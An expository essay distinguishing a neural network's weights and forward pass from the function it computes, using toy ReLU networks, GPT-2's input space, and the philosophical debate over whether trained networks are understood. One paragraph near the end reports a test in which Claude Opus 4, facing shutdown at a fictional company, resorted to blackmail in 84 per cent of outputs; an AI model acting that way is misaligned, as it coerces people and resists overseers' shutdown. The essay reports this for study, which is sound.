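# The operations of a neural network and the function they compute: which is known, and what that knowledge gives

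## The operations, the function they compute, and the function the training aimed at

An artificial neural network is a large arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the form of the formula, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers until the formula's results come close to those in a set of examples. Neural networks recognise speech, classify photographs and forecast the weather. The large language models behind chatbots are networks that continue a text one piece at a time.

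A trained network can be described exactly by the arithmetic operations that turn an input into an output, or by the function they compute, which pairs every possible input with its output. The operations fully determine the function, but someone can know all of them without knowing everything about the function, though people often treat the two as one piece of knowledge. For example, someone who knows every operation may still be unable to say whether any input produces a particular output.

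### Weights, architecture and forward pass

A neural network is built from artificial neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a factor (a weight), adds up the products and one further constant (the bias), and applies a simple fixed function (the activation function) to the sum. A common activation function is ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, on the inputs 3 and 4, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias 1 computes 2·3 − 1·4 + 1 = 3, and ReLU leaves the 3 unchanged. On the inputs 0 and 4, the sum is −3, and ReLU turns it into 0.

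A network's neurons are arranged in layers. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes a layer as the map from x to f(A·x + b), where A is a table of weights, b is a list of biases and f is the activation function. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. The architecture is the part of this arrangement that training does not change: the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, their connections and the activation functions. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes an architecture as a set of networks that share a structure and differ in the values of their weights and biases. Training selects one network from this set. From here on, "weights" includes the biases, so the weights and the architecture together determine every operation.

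The forward pass is the sequence of arithmetic operations that turns one input into one output, using the fixed weights. Although nobody writes a trained network by hand like a program, it still follows, in Bollig's words, "a precise sequence of instructions". Anyone who has the weights can carry out these instructions without using judgement, and can do so with pencil and paper if the network is small. Language models add some operations to the ones above, which are also fixed arithmetic. One of them, softmax, turns a list of numbers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each number and dividing each result by the total. In exact arithmetic the same input always gives the same output, though real chips round their numbers.

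### The computed function

In mathematics, a function pairs each input with one output, regardless of how the output is calculated. The computed function of a network pairs every possible input with the output that the forward pass gives for it. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, call this function the network's "realization" and use separate symbols for it and the weights.

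The output depends on the weights as well as on the input, a point that *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) stresses because training relies on it. For a fixed input, one can calculate how a small change in each weight would change the output, and training uses these calculations to adjust the weights. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, and the computed function is the output as a function of the input alone.

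Three networks small enough to check by hand illustrate the differences between a network's operations, the function it computes and its results on tests. Each takes one number x and returns one number.

- Network A computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).
- Network B computes x + ReLU(−2x).
- Network C computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1000).

On the input −3, the two neurons of network A give 0 and 3, which add up to 3. Network B computes ReLU(6) = 6 and adds −3, which also gives 3. Here are the outputs on four inputs.

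| Input x | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| 1001 | 1001 | 1001 | 1002 |

Networks A and B both compute |x|, the absolute value of x. Testing individual inputs cannot prove this, since there are infinitely many, but an argument with two cases can. If x is zero or more, both networks give x + 0. If x is negative, A gives 0 − x and B gives x − 2x, which both equal −x. The equivalence can also be proved algebraically with the identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) makes much use of this identity. Replacing the bare x in network B with the left-hand side, and writing ReLU(−2x) as 2·ReLU(−x), gives network A.

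Two networks that give the same output on every input are functionally equivalent, whatever their operations. They can even differ in their number of layers. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) give an example in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*. In ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)), one ReLU feeds another, while in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), two stand side by side. Both return 0 for negative x, x itself between 0 and 1, and 1 for x above 1. Ramakrishnan's paper begins with the general fact, "Parameter space is not function space". Parameter space is the set of all possible settings of the weights, and many settings give the same function. So someone who knows only that a network computes |x| cannot tell what its intermediate values are. On the input −3, they are 0 and 3 in network A, and −3 and 6 in network B.

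Network C is network A plus one neuron, which outputs 0 unless x is greater than 1000. The two networks compute different functions, and their outputs differ at 1001, but a tester who tried every whole number from −1000 to 1000 would run 2001 tests and find no difference. Someone reading the formula would notice the difference sooner, because the constant 1000 appears in it. In a network with a billion weights, a change like this may come from the joint effect of many neurons, with no single constant that shows where it happens.

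### The target function

Training starts from examples, which are inputs paired with the outputs that somebody wants for them. In the usual set-up, as Boche and colleagues describe it, the examples are pairs (x, f(x)), where f is the target function, the input-output relation that training is meant to approximate. The learning algorithm looks for weights whose computed function approximates f. It measures the error with a loss, often the mean squared distance between the network's outputs and the wanted ones.

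Suppose the target is |x| and all the training examples lie between −100 and 100. Networks A, B and C then all have a loss of exactly zero. Network C's function differs from the target for every x above 1000, but the loss does not measure this because no training example lies there. The usual safeguard is to test the network on examples kept out of training. As *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* describes the practice, developers accept a network that does well on these examples and usually put it to use. If the test examples come from the same range as the training examples, network C also does well on the test.

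We can write down the target function |x| and compare it with the function a network computes, but nobody can do this for most tasks that people give to neural networks. Bollig remarks that an exact definition of when a picture shows a dog and when it shows a cat would be extremely hard to write, and that if we had one we would probably not need the network. For this task, all we have of the target function is a purpose and a finite set of labelled pictures. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, mean the target function when they count "the mathematical function they are asked to approximate" among the things experts know. Knowing the target gives a good idea of what the network is for and a reasonable expectation about its outputs, but we may still not know how far the computed function departs from the target, or where.

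Another example from Bollig illustrates the gap with two networks of the same architecture, each with two inputs, three hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output), one output and 13 weights. The first computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). By Ramakrishnan's identity, the last two terms equal x₂, so the network returns x₂ plus the amount, if any, by which x₁ exceeds x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and Bollig calls it "less clear" what this network computes. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93).

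Suppose someone trained the second network to return the larger number, as the first does. Its errors are small in these three trials but larger for some other inputs. For example, (100, 0) gives 107.9, and (−5, −5) gives 0.07 instead of −5. We can also conclude from the weights, without running the network, that its output is never below 0.07, because the three factors in the last layer are positive, a ReLU never gives a negative number, and the last bias is 0.07. The network is therefore wrong whenever both inputs are negative.

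The description "x₂ plus any lead that x₁ has over it" is a higher-level account of how the network solves its task, distinct from both the operations and the function they compute. When training has produced the network, such an account describes a learned procedure. Ordinary training starts from examples, and the weights do not state the procedure explicitly, so somebody has to discover it. When people build a network from an algorithm they already have, they know the procedure from the start. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning (2026)* sets out how to translate an explicit method, such as the Newton–Raphson procedure for finding the roots of an equation, step by step into a network, and contrasts this with classical approximation theory, in which the target function appears only through its inputs and outputs.

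### How large the function of a real network is

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and it is tiny compared with the models of 2026. Its input is a text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context, the longest input it can take, of 1,024 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). For each input, the forward pass computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write a longer text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the forward pass again.

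Each of GPT-2's 1,024 positions can hold any of 50,257 tokens, so the model has 50,257^1024, or about 10^4814, possible full-length inputs. Including shorter inputs raises the total by only about one part in 50,000. For comparison, a common estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10^80.

The function GPT-2 computes is therefore a finite table, with about 10^4814 rows of 50,257 probabilities each, which is too large to write out or store. Most of the rows are for gibberish, but even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, 10^1024 rows would remain. The weights determine every row, and in the largest version they are about 1.5 billion numbers, or roughly six gigabytes at four bytes each.

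Doubling the context squares the number of inputs in the table. For a model with GPT-2's vocabulary and a context of a million tokens, that number would have about 4.7 million digits.

The training text is small compared with the number of rows. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on slightly over eight million documents, about 40 gigabytes of text. Since a token takes up at least one byte, this text contains at most 40 billion examples of which token comes next. Nearly all rows have no example, and it is hard even to say what the target function should be on a random string of tokens. The computed function still has a definite entry for each of these rows.

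A function is surveyable if it is small or orderly enough for a person, or a feasible computation, to take in all of it. The function |x| is surveyable despite having infinitely many inputs, because two cases cover them all. GPT-2's table is far too big to survey row by row, and nobody has found an order in it that would let a short description replace the rows.

### Three kinds of question

How useful it is to know a network's operations depends on the question. A single-input question is about the output on one given input, such as what network C returns at 1001, or which token GPT-2 assigns the highest probability after a certain paragraph. Running the forward pass once answers it. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2026) treats networks as a kind of database that can be queried, and this is its simplest example of a query. Whether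 the output is correct also depends on the target function.

An all-inputs question is whether some input, or every input, gives an output of a certain kind. For example, does network C ever differ from |x|? Bollig lists several that matter in practice. A loan-granting network is fair, in one precise sense, if it never gives different decisions to two applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature such as gender. An image classifier is robust if no small change to any picture in a given set changes the picture's label. A small network can safely replace a large one if the two choose the same label on every input that matters.

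One run at x = 1001 proves that network C differs from the absolute value, but runs can prove that network A never does only if they cover every input. The proof for network A came instead from the argument with two cases, and the answer about the floor of 0.07 in Bollig's example came from an argument about signs. Both arguments required knowing the weights and reasoning from them. Such reasoning is easy for tiny networks but can be very hard in general, as Grohe and colleagues prove for some quite simple queries.

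An average question is about how often, or to what degree, something happens over a stated distribution of inputs. The distribution specifies how likely each input is, and the question has no answer without it. Network C's average error as a version of |x| is zero over inputs spread evenly between −10 and 10, but 250 over inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2000. Each forward pass gives one term of the average, so in practice people run the network on a sample of inputs and report an estimate. A sample can easily miss a rare fault. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1001, network C goes wrong only between 1000 and 1001, and there is about a 37 per cent chance that a thousand random tests all miss that interval.

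The usual score for a language model, perplexity, is an average of this sort. It is computed from the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, and lower is better. Radford and colleagues tested the largest GPT-2 on several collections of text without further training. With the same weights, its perplexity was 18.34 on WikiText-2, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and 42.16 on the One Billion Word Benchmark, whose sentences are in shuffled order. Boche and colleagues add that a global measure of failure of this kind gives no guarantee for an individual input, which may matter most to a user with one photograph or paragraph.

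Grohe and colleagues also give a test for whether a question is about the function. They call a query "model-agnostic" if it has the same answer for any two networks that compute the same function. Examples are whether the output ever exceeds 1000 and what the average error is over a stated distribution. Queries about how many neurons a network has, or which neurons could be removed with negligible effect, are not model-agnostic. Networks A and B have the same answers to all model-agnostic queries but can differ on others, which can only be answered by looking at the operations.

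Having a network's weights means having the rule that fixes its output for every input, but not a survey of all the input-output pairs, of which GPT-2 has 10^4814. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that we know the function, in the sense of having surveyed it, because we have the weights. It is also a mistake to conclude that nothing about the function is known exactly because we don't understand it, since we know the value of every weight and anyone can run the network on an input to get its output. Researchers argue in print over whether people already understand trained networks, and a good part of that argument depends on whether a writer has in mind the rule or the survey of pairs.

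## The dispute over whether trained networks are already understood

In May 2026 Guest and colleagues, of Radboud University Nijmegen, published a preprint disputing the claim that nobody knows how neural networks work. They liken the claim to mysterianism, the view that human beings cannot understand the human mind. They write that applying such a view to a machine that people made is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". Many of their opponents accept nearly every fact the preprint lists. The two sides disagree about whether those facts amount to understanding, partly because they use the words "function" and "algorithm" in different senses.

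### The case that people already understand networks

Guest and colleagues say that experts know a network's mechanistic structure, because people designed and built it. They say experts also know its functional role, which is what the network is for, and the mathematical function it is supposed to approximate.

The preprint then moves from the single neuron to the whole network by way of logistic regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will have a stroke, given their age and blood pressure. Logistic regression is equivalent to a single artificial neuron that replaces ReLU with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to turn the sum z into a probability. Statisticians understand logistic regression, and a network consists of many similar units joined together. Guest and colleagues ask why we should no longer understand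 the system when it has hundreds or thousands of units instead of one.

One objection to the view that trained networks are already understood is that nobody can predict what a large network will do. Defenders of this view reply that the same is true of all computational systems, and give the example of the double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. It is not considered a mystery, even though physicists who can write down its equations of motion cannot predict where a vigorously swinging one will be after a few minutes. Tiny errors in measuring its starting position grow too quickly.

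People who say that trained networks are already understood admit one gap in that understanding, the data that a network holds in compressed form. They compare the network to a database of scanned documents, whose contents are interesting but whose search language is not. In their view, a network stores data and returns correlations, and anything we don't understand is a feature of the world the data came from. They add that "understanding" has no technical meaning in this debate, and that talk of mystery helps to sell the product.

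Eddy Keming Chen and others argued from the behaviour of language models that these already have human-level intelligence. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that only the human mind is a black box. According to Vannacci, designers know a language model's operating principles, "statistical optimization of token prediction", and this mechanism is enough to explain what the model does.

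Vannacci would accept evidence of general intelligence only if "the known mechanism" could not fully account for a system's behaviour, and adds that such intelligence is possible in principle. But "the known mechanism" could mean two things. It could be the general principle that training adjusts the weights until the network predicts the next token well. This principle is short and well known, but it applies equally to a model that answers a question correctly and to one that gets it wrong, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The mechanism could also be the forward pass with a model's own weights, which accounts for every output of any possible network. On this second reading, no neural network could ever supply the evidence Vannacci asks for.

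Vannacci also concedes that a model's complexity makes it hard to retrace the steps behind an output. But a program can record every arithmetic step of a forward pass, so the steps that are hard to retrace must be of another kind.

### The case that something in the middle is missing

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a machine that processes information. The computational level is the goal of the processing, the algorithmic level is the method and the way the machine represents information, and the implementation level is the physical realisation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply these levels to neural networks. (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks work internally.) They place both the multiplications by the weights and the chips that carry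 them out at the implementation level, where they say we know "essentially all there is to know formally". But in their view researchers typically do not know how a model performs a given task, because no human planned how it would do so.

In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges makes nearly the same distinction. People understand the architecture, the training method and the objective, because someone had to write the code for each, but they do not understand the resulting network. Gyges asked a chatbot for a poem about bees in trochaic hexameter. The metre came from the request and the knowledge of bees from the training text, but Gyges cannot say what in the model's matrices caused this particular poem.

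A published reply to the preprint uses chess programs to show why the dispute matters. Someone trying to beat a program that people wrote by hand may know its goal and see every instruction it executes, but this is of little help until they learn how it chooses moves. If it looks only three moves ahead, they can prepare a threat that takes four. If it only looks up stored positions, a few odd moves will lead to a position it has not stored. People who train a network to play chess show it examples or let it play games. They do not tell it whether to memorise or calculate, or how far ahead to look, so somebody has to find out afterwards.

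In earlier work, Guest and Martin argued that one cannot infer a mechanism from behaviour. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) recounts their example of two clocks, one digital and one analogue, that look identical from the outside. It also recalls Rosa Cao of Stanford asking, in a public discussion, about two students who pass an exam, one by cheating and one by understanding the subject.

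Two clocks that keep time always give the same reading, just as networks A and B compute |x| by different operations and agree on every input. The students, however, agree only on one exam and might differ on another, and the chess programs are like the students. So the claim that different procedures fail on different inputs is true only of procedures that compute different functions, and a person who cares only about outputs has no reason to prefer network A's operations to network B's. Knowing the procedure is still useful to that person, because it may be a quick way to learn where the function goes wrong.

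The chess example also weakens the comparison with a database. Suppose one network scores a position by adding up the values of the pieces, such as three points for a knight and five for a rook. This drastically compresses the games it learned from, since any two positions with the same pieces get the same score. Another network, trained on the same games, might also take account of how exposed each king is. Someone who had studied all the games could not tell from them which network they were playing, so knowing the data is not enough to know how a network treats a new position. Gyges similarly argues that "just statistics" is correct but as uninformative about a given network as "just water" is about a given river.

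### From one unit to many

Few dispute the premise of the argument from logistic regression. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a neuron "does nothing surprising or mysterious", yet it is no longer practically possible to predict from small models what abilities will appear in larger ones. Understanding the individual neuron therefore leaves something about the network unexplained.

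A single logistic unit is easy to understand as a whole. If the weight on blood pressure is positive, higher blood pressure raises the estimated risk, whatever the patient's age. A reader can tell from the signs of the weights which way each measurement changes the estimated risk for every possible patient. They can also find the combination with the highest estimated risk in any range of ages and blood pressures without trying them all.

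In a single logistic unit, raising a given input always pushes the output in the same direction. This need not be true when units feed other units. For example, the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with inputs that are each 0 or 1, returns 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output when x₂ is 0 and lowers it when x₂ is 1.

Critics of the preprint emphasize this extra power. Large enough networks can in principle approximate any function, as *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) notes, while a single unit cannot. But the extra power does not by itself refute Guest and colleagues. The small network above can do what no logistic unit can, yet anyone can understand it completely by checking four cases. The approximation theorem also doesn't establish what a given trained network computes, or whether training ever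 finds the more interesting possibilities.

The better objection is that we understand logistic regression in two ways. We know how to calculate its result, and we can tell from its weights how it behaves on all inputs. We can also calculate the result of a network of any size, because that only takes more of the same kind of calculation, but we can't tell from its weights how it behaves on all inputs. That ability was a large part of why we called logistic regression well understood.

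### Two meanings of "function"

The third item on the preprint's list is the function that networks are "asked to approximate", which is the target function. A few lines later, the preprint concludes that experts "grasp the computational properties of these systems", but those properties belong to the trained network and depend on the function it computes. The preprint has therefore switched from one meaning of "function" to another. Someone who knows only the role and the target function cannot tell network A from network C.

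Guest and colleagues could answer that the first item on their list, the mechanistic structure, closes the gap, because the weights and architecture completely determine the function the network computes. This is right, but it also means that the third item adds nothing, and that all the knowledge in question is knowledge of the rule (what philosophers call the function's intension, as opposed to its extension, the set of input-output pairs).

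Their reason for saying that we know the structure is also weaker than it looks. They say we know it because we designed and built it, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that networks "aren't built; they're grown". Engineers choose the architecture and the training method, but nobody chooses the billions of weights. We know the weights because they are in a file, and a stranger who downloads the file knows as much about the operations as the company that trained the model. So they are right that we know the structure, but our having designed the network explains only how we know its architecture.

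The double pendulum example was meant to show that knowing the rule is enough. A network differs from the pendulum in two respects, only one of which favours the preprint. Physicists fail to predict the pendulum because they cannot measure its starting position exactly. For a network, we have the exact input and can compute the output with a forward pass, so we can predict its response to a single input better than we can predict the pendulum's motion.

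For questions about all inputs, we know more about a double pendulum than about a large trained model. If friction is negligible, the pendulum's total energy stays the same, so neither weight can rise above a height that a physicist can calculate from the starting position. This holds even for swings nobody can predict. Physicists say they understand the double pendulum partly because they have such results. Comparable results exist for tiny networks, such as the lower bound of 0.07 on the outputs in Bollig's example. We also know some general facts about a large trained model, for instance that its next-token probabilities add up to 1, but this is equally true of a model with random weights, so we learn nothing from it about what training achieved.

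### Two meanings of "algorithm"

The forward pass is an algorithm in the textbook sense of a finite list of definite steps, so we know the algorithm of every network whose weights we have. Critics who say the algorithms inside networks are unknown mean learned procedures, such as looking three moves ahead in a game.

Marr's levels do not settle which sense is the proper one. His implementation level, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote him, is about how a method can "be realized physically". The forward pass is the same arithmetic on any chip, or on paper, so one could instead put it at the algorithmic level and leave only the hardware at the implementation level. The algorithmic level would then be known and the critics' slogan would be false, though nobody had learned anything new about networks. According to *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, psychologists and philosophers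 have argued about this placement since the 1980s, debating whether neural networks are implementation-level models of the mind or rival accounts of its algorithms. Some used the first answer as a reason to ignore networks altogether.

If we say "forward pass" and "learned procedure" instead, neither side has to give up its main point. Guest and colleagues are right that the forward pass contains no unknown step and that an unpredicted output is not evidence of a hidden mind. The published reply to them agrees that "they may be conscious" doesn't follow from "we don't understand networks". But to show that people understand trained networks in general, Guest and colleagues would need to show that the weights let us answer all-inputs questions with feasible effort, or else argue that understanding a machine doesn't require such answers. The second would set an unusual standard, since we expect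 an engineer who understands a bridge to know what load it can bear.

The critics are right that knowing a network's weights is not the same as knowing the procedure it learned. But they still have to show that there is such a procedure, meaning a true description of the network that is much shorter than the weights. Gyges doubts that there always is, because in a system with nothing wasted, the only correct explanation of what it does may be the whole system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope otherwise. The weak form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems. They present the principle as a conjecture, offer no arguments for its truth, and say that without it their field would face "unassailable roadblocks".

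Even a good description of a network may fail on some inputs. "It looks three moves ahead" might be true of a chess network in every game examined but false in certain endgames, just as "it computes |x|" is true of network C only up to 1000. Such a description is therefore a hypothesis about the function the network computes. Researchers can test it by experiment, but they can be certain that it holds for all inputs only if someone proves it.

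### A proof that explains little

A trace is a record of all the steps in a forward pass. For network B, x + ReLU(−2x), the trace on the input −3 has three lines: −2 · (−3) = 6, ReLU(6) = 6 and −3 + 6 = 3. Each line follows from the weights, the input and the lines above it, so in exact arithmetic the trace is a formal proof that f(−3) = 3. Every forward pass gives such a proof. For the largest GPT-2 and an input of full length, the proof would contain more than a trillion multiplications and would establish the output for that input only.

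A trace scores perfectly on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's notion of explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate results also match the network's. For example, the explanation "split the number into its positive part and its negative part, then add their sizes" turns −3 into 0 and 3, then adds them to get 3. Both networks also output 3, but only network A has 0 and 3 as intermediate results. The explanation is therefore behaviourally faithful to both networks but explanatorily faithful only to A. A trace consists of the network's own intermediate results, so it matches them exactly.

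But they also connect understanding with compression. On this account, someone understands a set of observations if they have a shorter description that lets them reproduce the observations or predict further ones. The trace for −3 is longer than the fact it proves and gives no prediction for −4, so by this standard it is a poor explanation. The earlier two-case argument is also a proof about network B, but it is a better explanation because it covers every input in about the same length. Large models are hard to understand, then, because we have a proof for each output we have computed but seldom an argument that covers many outputs at once.

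### Claims of full knowledge and of none

In an earlier exchange, Matt Welsh wrote in the January 2023 issue of Communications of the ACM that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work", and repeated the point in a letter that July. Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, answered on the magazine's blog by asking what such understanding would consist of. People look inside an image classifier for a node that stands for a dog's wet nose, and are puzzled when they find none. Hill sees no reason to expect one, since we may recognise dogs by their gait or the tilt of the head without being aware of it. Nobody would expect to find nodes for blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm either, though people once sorted personalities by them. Hill ends by claiming that "we know exactly how deep learning works".

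This is a good argument against expecting to find our own concepts in a network, but it does not show that there is nothing to find. Gyges, for example, reports research suggesting that language models add whole numbers by treating them as positions on a circle or helix and rotating, a method few people would have thought to look for. The two quoted claims do not contradict each other, because Welsh's is about large models that are already trained and Hill's is about deep learning as a general technique. Hill also accepts that we cannot force the results into familiar concepts.

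Press reports and company statements often make the opposite mistake from the preprint, implying that nothing about networks is understood because their learned procedures are not. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in an essay that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". SignalFire's *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026), an article from an investment firm, quotes him alongside a similar sentence from an IBM blog and the *New York Times* headline "We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works". Anyone with the weights can inspect the calculation itself, but a reader of these statements could easily conclude that it is secret.

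An older magazine article, Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, makes the more careful claim that we can know everything about what networks are doing, since they are computer programs, but very little about how or why. Even this is true only if "what they are doing" means the operations they perform, because nobody knows what a large network would do on every input.

In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) objects to how companies use such statements, though he thinks Amodei's sentence is accurate in its context. He writes that "we know how LLMs work", and later that we don't know how the networks "process all that math". The second remark is mistaken if taken literally, because the mathematics is the part we know, but it makes sense as a remark about learned procedures.

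Salvaggio discusses a test in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails from an engineer who planned to shut it down and who seemed to be having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of the texts it produced. Salvaggio finds this unsurprising, since the scenario left the model a choice between blackmail and accepting the shutdown, and a model produces text that suits its prompt. That principle makes some blackmail likely, but the testers had to run the model and count to find out whether the rate was 84 per cent or 8.

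## Whether knowing a rule is knowing everything that follows from it

Anyone who has a network's weights has a rule that fixes every output. Whether that person also knows the outputs is a case of an older question about what it takes to know a function or a machine. Most of the logicians and philosophers who asked it had infinite functions or unwritten rules in mind, so their arguments need some adjusting before they apply to a file of weights.

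### Functions as rules and functions as sets of pairs

Alonzo Church's *The Calculi of Lambda-Conversion* (1941) defines a function as "a rule of correspondence" that leads from one thing, the argument, to another, the value. Church describes two ways to decide whether functions are the same. Functions in extension are the same if they accept the same arguments and give the same value for each. Functions in intension can still differ when they always give the same results, because their rules may differ in meaning.

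Mathematicians today usually take the extensional view and identify a function with a set of ordered pairs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus*. On this view, networks A and B are the same function because both compute |x|, though they are different rules.

Church adds that "difference in meaning" is vague and that one can make it exact in various ways, so there are many notions of a function in intension, some stricter than others. Four networks that all compute |x| illustrate this:

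- ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is network A
- ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x), which swaps A's two neurons
- 2·ReLU(x/2) + ReLU(−x), which halves the weight going into a neuron and doubles the weight coming out
- x + ReLU(−2x), which is network B

Comparing the weights entry by entry gives four different rules. Ignoring the order of the neurons leaves three, also ignoring rescaling leaves two, and comparing only inputs and outputs leaves one. So to claim that we know a network's rule, we need a standard for when two rules are the same.

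Church also reverses the usual order of definition. Mathematicians generally fix a function's possible arguments and values first and then pair them up, whereas Church starts with the operation and lets its arguments be whatever it applies to. GPT-2's function came about in Church's way. Nobody listed the texts it should cover, and it has a value for every text the forward pass applies to, including gibberish.

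One version of Church's calculus includes a symbol for the identity of functions. To keep its rules finitary, so that people could apply them in finitely many mechanical steps, Church had to give up reading the expressions as functions in extension. Functions in extension are identical if they give the same output for every input. People who compare networks face a similar choice. They can quickly check whether two weight files match, but checking whether two networks compute the same function requires an answer that covers every input.

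### Sense as an algorithm

The idea that we can pick out one thing in several ways goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege. In 1892 he distinguished an expression's denotation, the thing it names, from its sense, which includes the way it presents that thing. He held that whole sentences are names too, and that every true sentence denotes the True and every false sentence the False, so two true sentences can differ only in sense.

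Frege did not define sense, but in 1994 the logician Moschovakis proposed a definition in *Sense and denotation as algorithm and value*. He begins with the sentences "1 + 0 = 1", "there exist infinitely many primes" and "there exist infinitely many twin primes" (primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13). We know that the first two are true, but nobody knows whether the third is. We still understand all three, and we understand them differently.

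He proposes that the sense of a sentence is the algorithm that computes its truth value. The algorithm for "everyone in this room knows somebody in it, or somebody in this room is asleep" goes through the people one by one, looking for someone in the room whom each of them knows, and also goes through everyone looking for a sleeper. The sentence is true if the first search succeeds for every person or the second finds a sleeper. A person who understands the sentence grasps this procedure, even without having entered the room.

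Moschovakis distinguishes an algorithm from a program, which is a text that expresses the algorithm as a sentence expresses its sense. Greek has a single word for men whose wives are sisters. "Niarchos and Onassis married sisters" faithfully translates a Greek sentence that uses this word, because we would check both sentences in the same way. "Niarchos and Onassis were rivals" is also true, but it isn't a translation. Similarly, programs in different languages can express the same algorithm for GPT-2's forward pass, while networks A and B compute the same value by different algorithms.

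On this account, we can grasp a sense without being able to find the denotation. If the room held infinitely many people, the search might never end, but the instructions would still be precise. Moschovakis quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett's reading of Frege, on which the procedures need not be ones "we ourselves are capable of following". We understand the sentence "some text makes GPT-2 give the token 'Tuesday' a probability above 0.99" because we know what we would have to do to check it. This search would end, after at most about 10^4814 forward passes.

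Moschovakis also proves that a mechanical procedure can decide whether two expressions in the formal languages he studies have the same sense, provided the language has finitely many basic symbols. "P and Q" has the same sense as "Q and P", but "not not P" has a more complex sense than "P". Comparing two procedures can be much easier than comparing their results. For example, we can settle whether the twin-prime sentence has the same sense as "1 + 0 = 1", although nobody yet knows whether the two have the same truth value.

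### Knowing premises without knowing their consequences

Many formal theories of knowledge treat a person who knows some facts as knowing everything that follows from them. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, because no actual person knows all the consequences of what they know. For example, people know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. If these theories were right, anyone who knew GPT-2's weights and architecture would know every truth about the function it computes, because all those truths follow from them.

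The philosopher Robert Stalnaker observed that many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but get stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1591. The two questions have the same content, so it is hard to say whether these people know the fact.

In 2011, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that much of what we call knowledge is the ability to answer a whole family of questions in a reasonable amount of time. Knowing Spanish is an example. On this view, there is no paradox in a person having a fast method for multiplying but none for factoring.

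Aaronson also applied the idea to single numbers. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has about 13 million digits. There must be a larger prime, because there is always a prime between any whole number greater than 1 and its double. A simple program that tests one number after another is certain to find the first one. If knowing a procedure that finds a number counted as knowing the number, anyone could have broken the record by saying "the first prime above 2^43,112,609 − 1".

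Aaronson's explanation is that we have a fast method for writing out the digits of 2^k − 1, which takes a number of steps proportional to the number of digits. For the next prime after it, we know of no method that is guaranteed to be comparably fast. Size alone does not make a number unknown. The number 2^(2^1000) has too many digits for anyone ever to write down, but it would be odd to call it an unknown power of two. A proof can also change whether a number counts as known. If someone proved Cramér's conjecture, we would know that the gaps between primes are small enough for a quick search to be certain to succeed, and the next prime would then count as known.

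### What passes the test and what fails it

We can put the same demand to GPT-2 by asking, for each question, what method we have and how many forward passes it takes.

| Question about GPT-2 | Method | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| What probabilities does it give after this text? | Run it | 1 |
| Do its next-token probabilities always add up to 1? | Reason from the definition of softmax | 0 |
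| How often, over a stated distribution of texts, is a comma its most probable next token? | Run it on a random sample | About 18,500 |
| Which is the first text, in a fixed order, after which "Tuesday" has a probability above 0.99? | Try every text in turn | Up to about 10^4814 |

The figure of 18,500 comes from a standard statistical inequality and gives an estimate within one percentage point of the truth, with at least 95 per cent confidence. It would be the same whether the table had a thousand rows or 10^4814.

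We know GPT-2's function in the sense that we know how to multiply, which supports the claim by Guest and colleagues that experts are not ignorant about these systems.

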